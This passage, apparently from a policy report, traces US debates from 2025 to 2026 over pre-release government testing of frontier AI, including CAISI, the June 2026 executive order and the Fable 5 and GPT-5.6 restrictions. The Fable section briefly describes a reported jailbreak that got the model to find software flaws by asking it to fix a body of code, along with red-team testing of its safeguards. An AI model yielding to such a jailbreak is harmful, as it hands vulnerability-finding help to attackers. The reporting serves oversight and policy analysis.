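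ARI endorsed the bill that day. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, welcomed it as a change from a year in which Congress had debated whether to do away with AI regulation. He argued that if developers were right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress had to get serious about oversight to protect national security, families and workers. According to MacKenzie's announcement for ARI, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would also produce data for later laws. The energy secretary would send Congress recommendations every year.

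The bill also had support at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal view, calls the bill "an exciting step", despite a handful of small problems, because it would create an institution that could follow AI's rapid progress and support stronger governance.

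People with such different goals could support the bill partly because it left the hardest decision for later. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a model meets required safety criteria, which sounds like licensing. ARI and MIRI describe a milder requirement that a developer provide information and comply with the program before release. On that reading, the bill is closest to mandatory evaluation without a veto. The objection about missing tests also applies less to this bill than to CAIP's, because the government would be running tests partly to find out what the rules should be.

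CAIP closed before it could endorse the federal testing bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. On the day the bill was introduced, Newsom signed SB 53, a success for the groups that had put transparency first.

### Covering developers instead of models

The release of Mythos to a restricted group in April 2026 gave safety advocates a new chance to influence the White House. On May 11, after reports that the administration intended to screen frontier models before release, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent President Trump a letter, signed by Carson, that praised the plan and suggested how to carry it out.

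Carson's main suggestion was to define coverage by company instead of by model. A system's abilities now depend on how much computation it uses while working and on "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, as well as on how much computation went into training its model. A threshold based on the model alone could therefore miss a dangerous system. Carson proposed covering any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computation for frontier training in the past 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. A company could not avoid coverage by dividing itself into affiliates.

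ARI's rule would cover a company that trained two models in a year at a computing cost of $60 million each, because it would count the combined $120 million. SB 1047 would have covered neither model, because it counted each one separately. ARI's rule would also cover a frontier developer that spent only $20 million on training but earned $600 million from AI agents. Carson pointed out that small startups would remain exempt.

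The argument is convincing about scaffolding, but a dollar threshold can also become outdated. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million in two years, and a small company could then build it without review. Covering companies also does not determine which of their products need testing. A large developer may release dozens of minor updates a year, and the letter did not specify which should go to the government.

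Carson put cybersecurity first among the areas to test and asked the administration to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He listed deception, self-replication, automated AI research and manipulation as further areas to consider. Starting with cybersecurity partly answers the complaint that the tests don't exist, because cyber tests are much more settled than tests for deception. But in the letter he also asked for CAISI to develop the evaluation methods and for federal contracts to depend on the results. If the contract rule came into force first, companies would again have to wait for unfinished tests.

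Under that rule, a developer would need to complete the evaluation and receive a "greenlight for release" to qualify for federal contracts. This would amount to pre-approval for companies that wanted government business. Developers would also report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used in 2023.

Carson wanted safeguards against political abuse as well. Under his proposal, officials could not review a developer's models if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with that developer, and Congress's auditors could examine the program. He also asked for incident reports, because unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos even though Anthropic had not released it to the public, and a review before release would not have prevented that.

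The president could start much of this without Congress, but his successor could end it the same way, as Trump had done when he revoked Biden's order. Carson therefore urged Trump to work with Congress to put the new system into law.

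## 2025: developers turn against government approval

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, and this time argued against requiring government approval for new models. The Commerce Committee had called the hearing to discuss how to beat China in AI, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also testified. Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), contains no proposal for regulation, so his answers to senators are the best record of his position.

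### What Altman called disastrous

Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said that "standards" is often a code word for regulations and described SB 1047 as a California "DMV" for registering AI models. He then asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Tech Policy Press' transcript of the hearing.

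Cruz's question was loaded, and neither of his examples fits it well. SB 1047 would have let developers release models without the state's approval. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not make them wait for a regulator's permission. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said moments later that he didn't think anybody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval.

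Altman explained his answer by saying that a leading model needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that the United States would lose influence if rules held it back on any of them. Most of his explanation concerns chip factories and the right to train on other people's data. The part that applies to approving finished models is his claim that people will use someone else's products if regulation keeps the best American ones off the market.

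A better argument could start from the claim in his written testimony that the time needed to improve a model keeps falling. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill allowed 60 days for each permit. A review of that length would take up a third of the time a model spends as the best available if it leads for six months, and two-thirds if it leads for only three. But every American developer would face the same wait, so the advantage would go mainly to foreign developers.

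Tech Policy Press' introduction to the transcript broadened Altman's answer, reporting that he had called it disastrous to require developers to "vet their systems before rolling them out". thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quoted that summary and asked whether OpenAI was planning to release models without vetting them. Altman had not suggested this. He told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. Smith added that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that decided whether a model was safe to deploy. OpenAI's models therefore already needed approval, and Altman rejected a government process for granting it.

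### His three proposals from 2023

Altman had given the Senate a three-part plan in 2023. His answers in 2025 bear on each part:

| Proposal in 2023 | Position in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A new agency licenses the most capable models and can withdraw a license | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | Reversed |
| Models must pass specific safety tests before release | Industry should work out the standards, and a government body may adopt them later | Largely reversed, with no mention of a test that models must pass |
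| Independent experts audit models against the standards | Outside testing is valuable | He still backed the practice but did not ask for a legal duty |

The last row is the least certain. Hickenlooper asked only about evaluations "done voluntarily", so Altman's agreement doesn't show whether he would have opposed mandatory ones.

Altman did accept some regulation. When Schatz asked whether industry self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of it going too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. When the witnesses were asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

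Altman clearly rejected only one of the five degrees of obligation, pre-approval. His reply to Cruz does not rule out a law that requires a test without giving the government a veto. But he also asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and a compulsory test would delay some releases unless the developer could finish it while running its own tests.

### What the companies told the White House

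In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan to preserve American dominance in AI. The companies' March replies are more useful than the testimony because they contain actual proposals.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, give companies a single point of contact with the government. Companies could have their models tested on secure federal premises, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, those that took part would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as an example of such a law, and counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year.

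An exemption from state law would give companies a strong reason to join, but the plan set no standard that their models would have to meet. A company could join, get a bad result, release the model anyway and apparently keep the exemption. The government would learn more about frontier models, but the public would lose whatever protection the states had enacted.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create "voluntary technical evaluations" for major risks, and said the government should be able to evaluate models in areas where it has special expertise, such as weapons and cybersecurity. In a passage about foreign rules, it said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. Two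 years earlier, Google's Kent Walker had said licensing was worth exploring.

Google's most distinctive idea was "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of national security tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. This would give an American company a commercial reason to want a competent federal tester, since testing at home could replace separate tests in many other countries. But other governments would have to trust that tester, and they might not if companies could choose which models to submit.

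Microsoft supported NIST and asked for faster data center permits in its filing, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Meta warned that differing state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. IBM, which had opposed licensing in 2023, wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws.

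Anthropic (2025) went further on testing. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, hire experts and give them access to classified computing systems. NIST would then work with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department on tests for national security risks. Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. Its support for testing did not depend on relief from state laws.

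Anthropic's condition that the government first be able to gather and weigh the evidence is reasonable. But if the evidence comes mainly from voluntary tests, a developer could delay a mandate by withholding its most worrying model. Anthropic was already reporting that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, and it expected far more powerful systems as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It did not specify how much more evidence would be enough to justify a mandate.

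### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz ended the May hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a "10 year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great. He had already told Senator Cynthia Lummis that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

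Smith warned at the hearing that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation. Later in the hearing, he said the federal government should be able to lead, especially on "product safety and pre-release reviews". The two statements are compatible if the government can review a model without having to approve it, but Smith did not explain how such a review would work or whether it would be mandatory.

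That month the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into its budget proposal. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", with an exception for laws that make AI easier to build or use. thezvi objected that the proposal would block state laws without putting even a light federal law in their place.

This criticism is fair, and it is also a reason not to treat Altman's and Smith's answers as endorsements of the moratorium. Both men had asked for a federal approach, which the House text didn't provide. OpenAI's March filing was closer to the moratorium than Altman's answer was, because it proposed overriding state rules on frontier models in return for a voluntary program. Google also paired preemption with voluntary tests.

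Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times essay that June, Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt for a technology changing so quickly and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July.

### Anthropic puts transparency first

After the White House released its Action Plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but called transparency standards a crucial next step. In September the company endorsed California's SB 53, so at least one leading developer supported binding rules in 2025.

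Anthropic had still retreated from its position in 2023, when Amodei wanted compulsory tests that a model must pass before release. The law it supported in 2025 made companies publish their own plans and let them decide what to release. The company had moved from the strictest of the five degrees of obligation to the mildest, with compulsory testing as a possibility for later.

Anthropic later explained that the risks had not yet been clear enough to regulate precisely. This is consistent with its March filing, so the company doesn't seem to have invented the reason afterwards. A transparency law is also hard to get badly wrong, because officials don't need to know which tests matter or what score is too dangerous.

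But this explanation does not account for the change since 2023, when the risks were even less clear. That year Amodei predicted that models might be able to fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years. By 2025 that period was nearly over and Anthropic was reporting progress toward the capability he feared, yet it was asking for less. It may have lost confidence that officials could write good tests, or it may have concluded that Congress would not pass a testing law and that a transparency law was worth having in the meantime.

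### Why the companies turned

Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that Altman's fear was sincere, but later decided he had been too trusting. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) accused Altman of telling people what they wanted to hear. He said OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for regulation. If so, OpenAI was resisting a law that was likely to pass at a time when the US regulation it endorsed had barely been drafted.

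The lobbying makes Altman's change of position look smaller, though it doesn't prove that he was insincere in 2023. A company can want licenses for dangerous future systems and still dislike European rules for the products it already sells. Marcus exaggerated when he wrote that Altman was now trying to block AI regulation "at every turn", since Altman had told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough.

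Politics partly explains the change. President Trump wanted fewer rules, and OpenAI's filing opened by quoting his executive order and Vice President Vance. At the hearing, Cruz said before anyone testified that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported harmful regulation. A witness who wanted help with power plants and data centers had little to gain by asking this committee for a licensing agency. One interpretation in thezvi's post is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the prevailing mood. But Microsoft's position began to change before Trump won the election, and its joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz came out four days before his victory.

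The companies emphasized China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that OpenAI considered at best equal to several American ones. OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". But when Cruz asked Altman in May how important DeepSeek was, Altman said it was "not a huge deal". Anthropic reported that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious, and argued that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly. So R1's release can't explain the turn against government approval unless OpenAI had some further reason to see it as a case for lighter rules.

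Altman also cited Europe, where he said a "long process" kept OpenAI from launching new products on time. He did not name the law responsible, but it was probably not the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not take effect until August 2025. Lummis blamed the EU's privacy law for limiting Europeans' access to AI. Such delays harm users and are a good reason to worry about slow regulators, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a short safety test.

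Commercial interest is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's change of position. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have exempted the models OpenAI was selling at the time. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his forecast, OpenAI would soon have needed a license under the proposal for its main product, which more than 500 million people were using each week. Licensing would have become expensive for OpenAI at about the time that the safety case for it should have become stronger.

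Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported that OpenAI had changed greatly since 2023. Half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and nearly 20% of the staff now worked in sales. Anthropic's position is also compatible with its commercial interests. It already published a safety policy and test results, so it would have to do little more under a law requiring other companies to do the same.

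Altman may also have changed his mind. He had spent two years dealing with regulators around the world, and he told Schatz that he had grown more worried about excessive regulation "as I've learned more about how the world works". But apart from the European delays, he gave no example of what he had learned, and he didn't explain whether the dangers that licensing was supposed to prevent still existed.

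Later events help only a little to choose among these explanations. Leading developers proposed mandatory testing in 2026, while Trump was still president and China was still competing, so neither his presidency nor Chinese competition can have made opposition inevitable. In September 2026 Altman called the administration's voluntary review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). But the White House had become more interested in reviewing models by then, so the companies could again have been following the government.

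Dated internal documents would be better evidence of why OpenAI's public position on licensing changed. If its executives gave up on licensing in early 2024, neither Trump's victory nor DeepSeek's R1 can have caused the change. If they still supported it in private in May 2025, Altman was adapting to his audience. A genuine change of view should appear in memos that discuss the dangers he described in 2023 and explain why a license would not reduce them. A commercial motive would more likely appear in estimates of what a delayed release would cost.

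## 2024 to June 2026: security think tanks make the case for government testers

The leading developers turned against government approval in 2025, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to test models. Security think tanks in Washington make a fuller case for government testers. They argue that some tests depend on secrets a company cannot hold by itself, that officials need to know what a model can do before an adversary has it, and that a tester paid by the developer may be too lenient.

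### Secrets, warning and independence

A company needs the government's help to lawfully test whether a model can assist in designing a nuclear weapon. Someone has to judge whether the model's answers are correct, and much of the information needed for that is classified. The government can clear some of the company's employees and approve a secure building, but only for work that an agency sponsors.

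Classified information also matters when a test concerns a particular target. The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, gives the example of testing whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit. Classified information matters much less for ordinary cyber tests, which a private firm can run on a practice network.

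The argument about early warning became more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Software companies need time to write patches, and their customers need time to install them. If officials learn of such a model early, defenders can start patching before another developer releases a similar one. The Institute for Progress says the government usually learns late, because companies keep much of their knowledge secret from competitors and their infrequent briefings to policymakers tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

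Early warning is a good reason to give officials access to models but a weaker reason to let them stop a release, because an agency can tell hospitals to repair their systems without blocking a model's release.

The argument about independence is also only partly convincing, because government testers would have conflicts of interest of their own. A developer that hires an evaluator can hire a different one next year, so the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Government employees don't depend on the developer's fees, but the Pentagon buys AI models and the Commerce Department promotes the industry.

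### Capacity first, with a mandate in reserve

These arguments support giving the government the ability to test models, but they don't establish that testing must be compulsory. A mandate adds little if developers willingly submit every important model, but much more if a developer might withhold its most dangerous one.

In November, the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, recommended funding CAISI properly and making it the government's lead agency on AI risks (CNAS, 2025). It also wanted the White House science office and CAISI to plan for compulsory information sharing and dangerous-capability tests, in case voluntary measures proved inadequate. The threat of a mandate could encourage companies to cooperate, but officials would find it hard to tell that cooperation had failed if they had never seen the model in question.

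The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a larger CAISI and a transparency law passed by Congress. CAISI would advise senior officials and frontier developers directly. The law would cover incident reports, whistleblower protection and how companies manage the risks of AI that does AI research.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, is the most detailed plan for the testing office. It calls the enlarged office "CAISI+" and would give it high-security computers and specialized staff. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of the memo, which has the same title, officials would use CAISI's voluntary agreements to develop procedures for getting access to a model in an emergency. The White House science office would study which legal powers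 the government lacks.

CSIS is more cautious about outside testing. It found no clear agreement among the states on mandatory third-party evaluations, and suggested that Congress build on the state laws already passed, most of which require companies to publish safety plans.

| Think tank | Main request | Nearest degree of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | A stronger CAISI, with a plan for compulsory tests in reserve | 2, then 3 if needed |
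| Institute for Progress | A larger CAISI and a transparency law | 2 for testing, 1 for disclosure |
| Federation of American Scientists and IAPS | A secure "CAISI+" with emergency access to models | 2 |
| CSIS | A federal law that draws on the states' frameworks | Mostly 1 |

None of these recommendations includes a veto over releases like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### The agreements of May 5

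On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. CAISI also runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that gives feedback on the work.

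Much of what the think tanks wanted therefore existed without a mandate, at least nominally. The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST did not specify how thorough they were or whether any had delayed a release or led a developer to change a model.

The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials were not blocking releases, but that their reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as quoted in Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Janet Vestal Kelly of Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative advocacy group, called the vetting of models "welcome news".

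The administration was considering a stricter policy. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible executive order that would allow the release of models with major security implications only "after they've been proven safe". Like Altman's 2023 licensing plan, the order would have reversed the usual burden of proof.

### The executive order of June 2

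President Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials had considered a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days, according to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq.

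The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give officials access to the model and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

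Officials could have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners. If the partners then used it for two weeks before everyone else, a participating developer could wait 44 days to release it publicly.

The order is much narrower than the think tanks' argument. Its benchmarking applies only to cyber capabilities, although secrets are most useful for judging whether a model can help with nuclear and other weapons. The order does not name CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. CAISI could still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements.

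The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only prevents officials from using that section as authority for a licensing system, though news reports often describe it as a ban on licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and another section of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, which soon became important.

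The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a critique of the order for letting the same authority set the standard and decide which models meet it. No technical experts outside that process could catch a mistake. The critique proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, private institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts, to assess the standards independently. This would add a check without making the tests public, though the assessors would still depend on government funding.

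### Two models held back

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 12 letter requiring the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

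The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. According to the company, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong interest in this account being accepted, but the letter contained no technical evidence against it.

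Before Fable's release, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at the release that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. The tests had not established how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government would withdraw a model, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over a narrow one would halt almost every new frontier release.

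*AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) concluded that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime. The Commerce Department dropped the license requirement on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Anthropic then restored global access to Fable, Bove (2026) reported on July 1 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

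In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, though Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had started with a limited preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part.

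CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", and the company announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

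That may have been legally true, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, so a White House request was hard to treat as optional. Mondaq's analysis of the June order had predicted that voluntary review could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk harm to its reputation and more scrutiny from security officials.

Both episodes strengthen the case for legislation. They suggest that models are dangerous, but they also show that the government could already keep a model off the market without a published standard or a deadline. Anthropic objected to the directive but wrote in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute. Such a law could give developers more protection than the supposedly voluntary system. It would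 also have to limit the use of export controls, or officials could use them to bypass the law.

### The framework finished in August

On August 3 the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not say what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested changes in late July. The White House still had not published the framework on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

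The government can reasonably keep the exact test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them, and an adversary could learn which weaknesses worried the government. Those risks do not justify hiding the deadlines, the confidentiality rules or how a company can challenge a decision.

In a letter before an August 4 meeting between the White House and AI companies, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats asked how officials judged a model to be a security risk, which agencies decided, what legal authority they used for export controls and what recourse a company had. The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models.

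Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about the main reason, telling Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mostly because they are cheap and easy to customize. He did agree that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse. His explanation fits DoorDash's plan to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. A company that mainly feared a sudden American shutdown would be more likely to move the sensitive work.

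### A small office with a large job

The United States has most of the leading AI developers but a much smaller testing office than Britain. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, with almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff in Britain.

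The think tanks' own figures show how far CAISI is from what they want:

| | Annual budget | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, minimum | $84 million | 8.4 |
| "CAISI+", low estimate | $67 million | 6.7 |
| "CAISI+", high estimate | $155 million | 15.5 |

CAISI+ would also cost $155 million to $275 million to set up. These amounts would greatly increase a small office's budget, though they are modest for the industry. The Institute for Progress's $84 million is less than the computing cost of the cheapest model that SB 1047 would have covered.

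The workload could grow quickly under a mandate. If each of the five developers with agreements submitted one model every two months, and each review took 30 days, CAISI would be reviewing an average of 2.5 frontier models at any time (5 × 30/60), not counting Chinese models or retests after updates. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, the whole $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

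Money alone would not fix the turnover. The administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's director has since run the center on an acting basis. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and its June blueprint for a federal law also called for a stronger center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The lack of capacity is a good reason to fund CAISI before making its tests compulsory, but not to reject a mandate permanently, since Congress controls the budget.

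### Leaks of models and secrets

Giving a model to the government creates another place from which someone could steal it. The danger is greatest for a version without safeguards, which a thief could use immediately. CAISI can avoid holding a copy by testing the model on the developer's servers, but it would then have to send any classified questions to the company's computers. For the most sensitive tests, either the government has to run the model on a secure system or the company needs its own.

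The CAISI+ memo proposes building a government facility to the "SL-5" standard, the highest of five security levels that RAND researchers devised for protecting AI models. That level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign intelligence services. Until the facility was ready, CAISI would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories. The June order is less specific but provides for protections against hackers, disloyal insiders and the misuse of companies' intellectual property.

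The memo also proposes exempting sensitive commercial information from public records requests. Companies would be more willing to share their secrets, but journalists and researchers would find it harder to learn whether CAISI had missed something. A narrower exemption could cover a model's design and parameters while leaving the test's conclusions open to request.

A developer's own servers are not perfectly safe either. Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it. The fair comparison is between the added risk of a government copy and the value of a test officials could not run any other way. This comparison favors transferring models for nuclear tests more than for routine hacking exercises.

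### Political misuse

A president could use a reviewer's power to punish a company he disliked or protect one he favored. Anthropic had reason to fear punishment because, before the June directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over safeguards on military use, and the two sides were in court. Even a justified restriction can look like retaliation during such a dispute.

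The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were reacting to what the models could do, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon and also had to wait. But OpenAI received a request in advance, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that its customers were already using. That difference could be due to politics, or to OpenAI having consulted the administration about GPT-5.6 since before the directive. Outsiders cannot tell which without the government's technical evidence.

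Officials could also show favoritism, less visibly, in their choice of trusted partners. Early access to the best model for finding vulnerabilities is commercially valuable, and the Federation of American Scientists points out in its critique that the June order sets no criteria for who qualifies. A security firm left out would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

As a safeguard, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked in May that no agency review a developer with which it was in a lawsuit or contract dispute. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would also help. These measures would do less about the opposite danger, that officials might soften a bad result for a favored company, because that company would not appeal. An outside assessor with the right to publish a dissent would help more in that case.

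Moving the testers closer to the president makes these safeguards more important. Reuters reported that Lutnick had invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in about April to help manage the center. Under the October plan, the three CAISI officials who moved to the White House would report to both men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move, and supporters told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. The public would have little chance of noticing such changes because CAISI had already stopped publishing its model assessments in June.

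## 2024 to June 2026: trade associations favour voluntary testing and one national rule

Technology trade associations began asking Congress to support government testers two years before the June order. They did so alongside think tanks and safety groups, some of which wanted much stricter laws. The associations wanted developers to remain free to refuse a test, and they wanted one federal rule to replace the states' AI laws.

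### Three letters to Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group, helped organize three joint letters in 2024. Its partners on the first, in April, included the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents makers of business software, according to ARI's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024). ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an association of technology companies, led the second and third letters. Gastfriend announced the second in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (2024).

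| Date in 2024 | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|
| April 23 | More than 80 | Fully fund NIST's budget request for AI work in fiscal year 2025 |
| July 29 | More than 45 | Pass a law authorizing the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI |
| October 21 | 66 | Pass that law before the end of the year |

In the October letter, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) and 64 co-signatories asked congressional leaders to merge two bipartisan bills, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The institute would do research and carry out "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of AI systems. The signatories warned that other countries would write the rules if the United States did not build up its own institute.

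OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed. The National Retail Federation, Lockheed Martin and Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, also signed. Four of the trade associations signed: ITI, BSA, TechNet (a network of technology executives) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice, the US Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress did not sign, but this is weak evidence of opposition because the organizers may not have asked them.

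The Center for AI Policy also signed, six months after publishing a bill that would have required a permit for every frontier model. It could agree with retailers and defense contractors because the letter called for an office but did not say whether anyone would have to use it. The center had reason to want expert testers trained, since a licensing agency would need them.

Businesses that only buy AI had a different reason. The July signatories argued that many companies had put off using AI because they were unsure of the risks, and that companies outside the technology industry could not design their own tests. They said a respected public institute could design the tests once for everybody. They also saw NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage.

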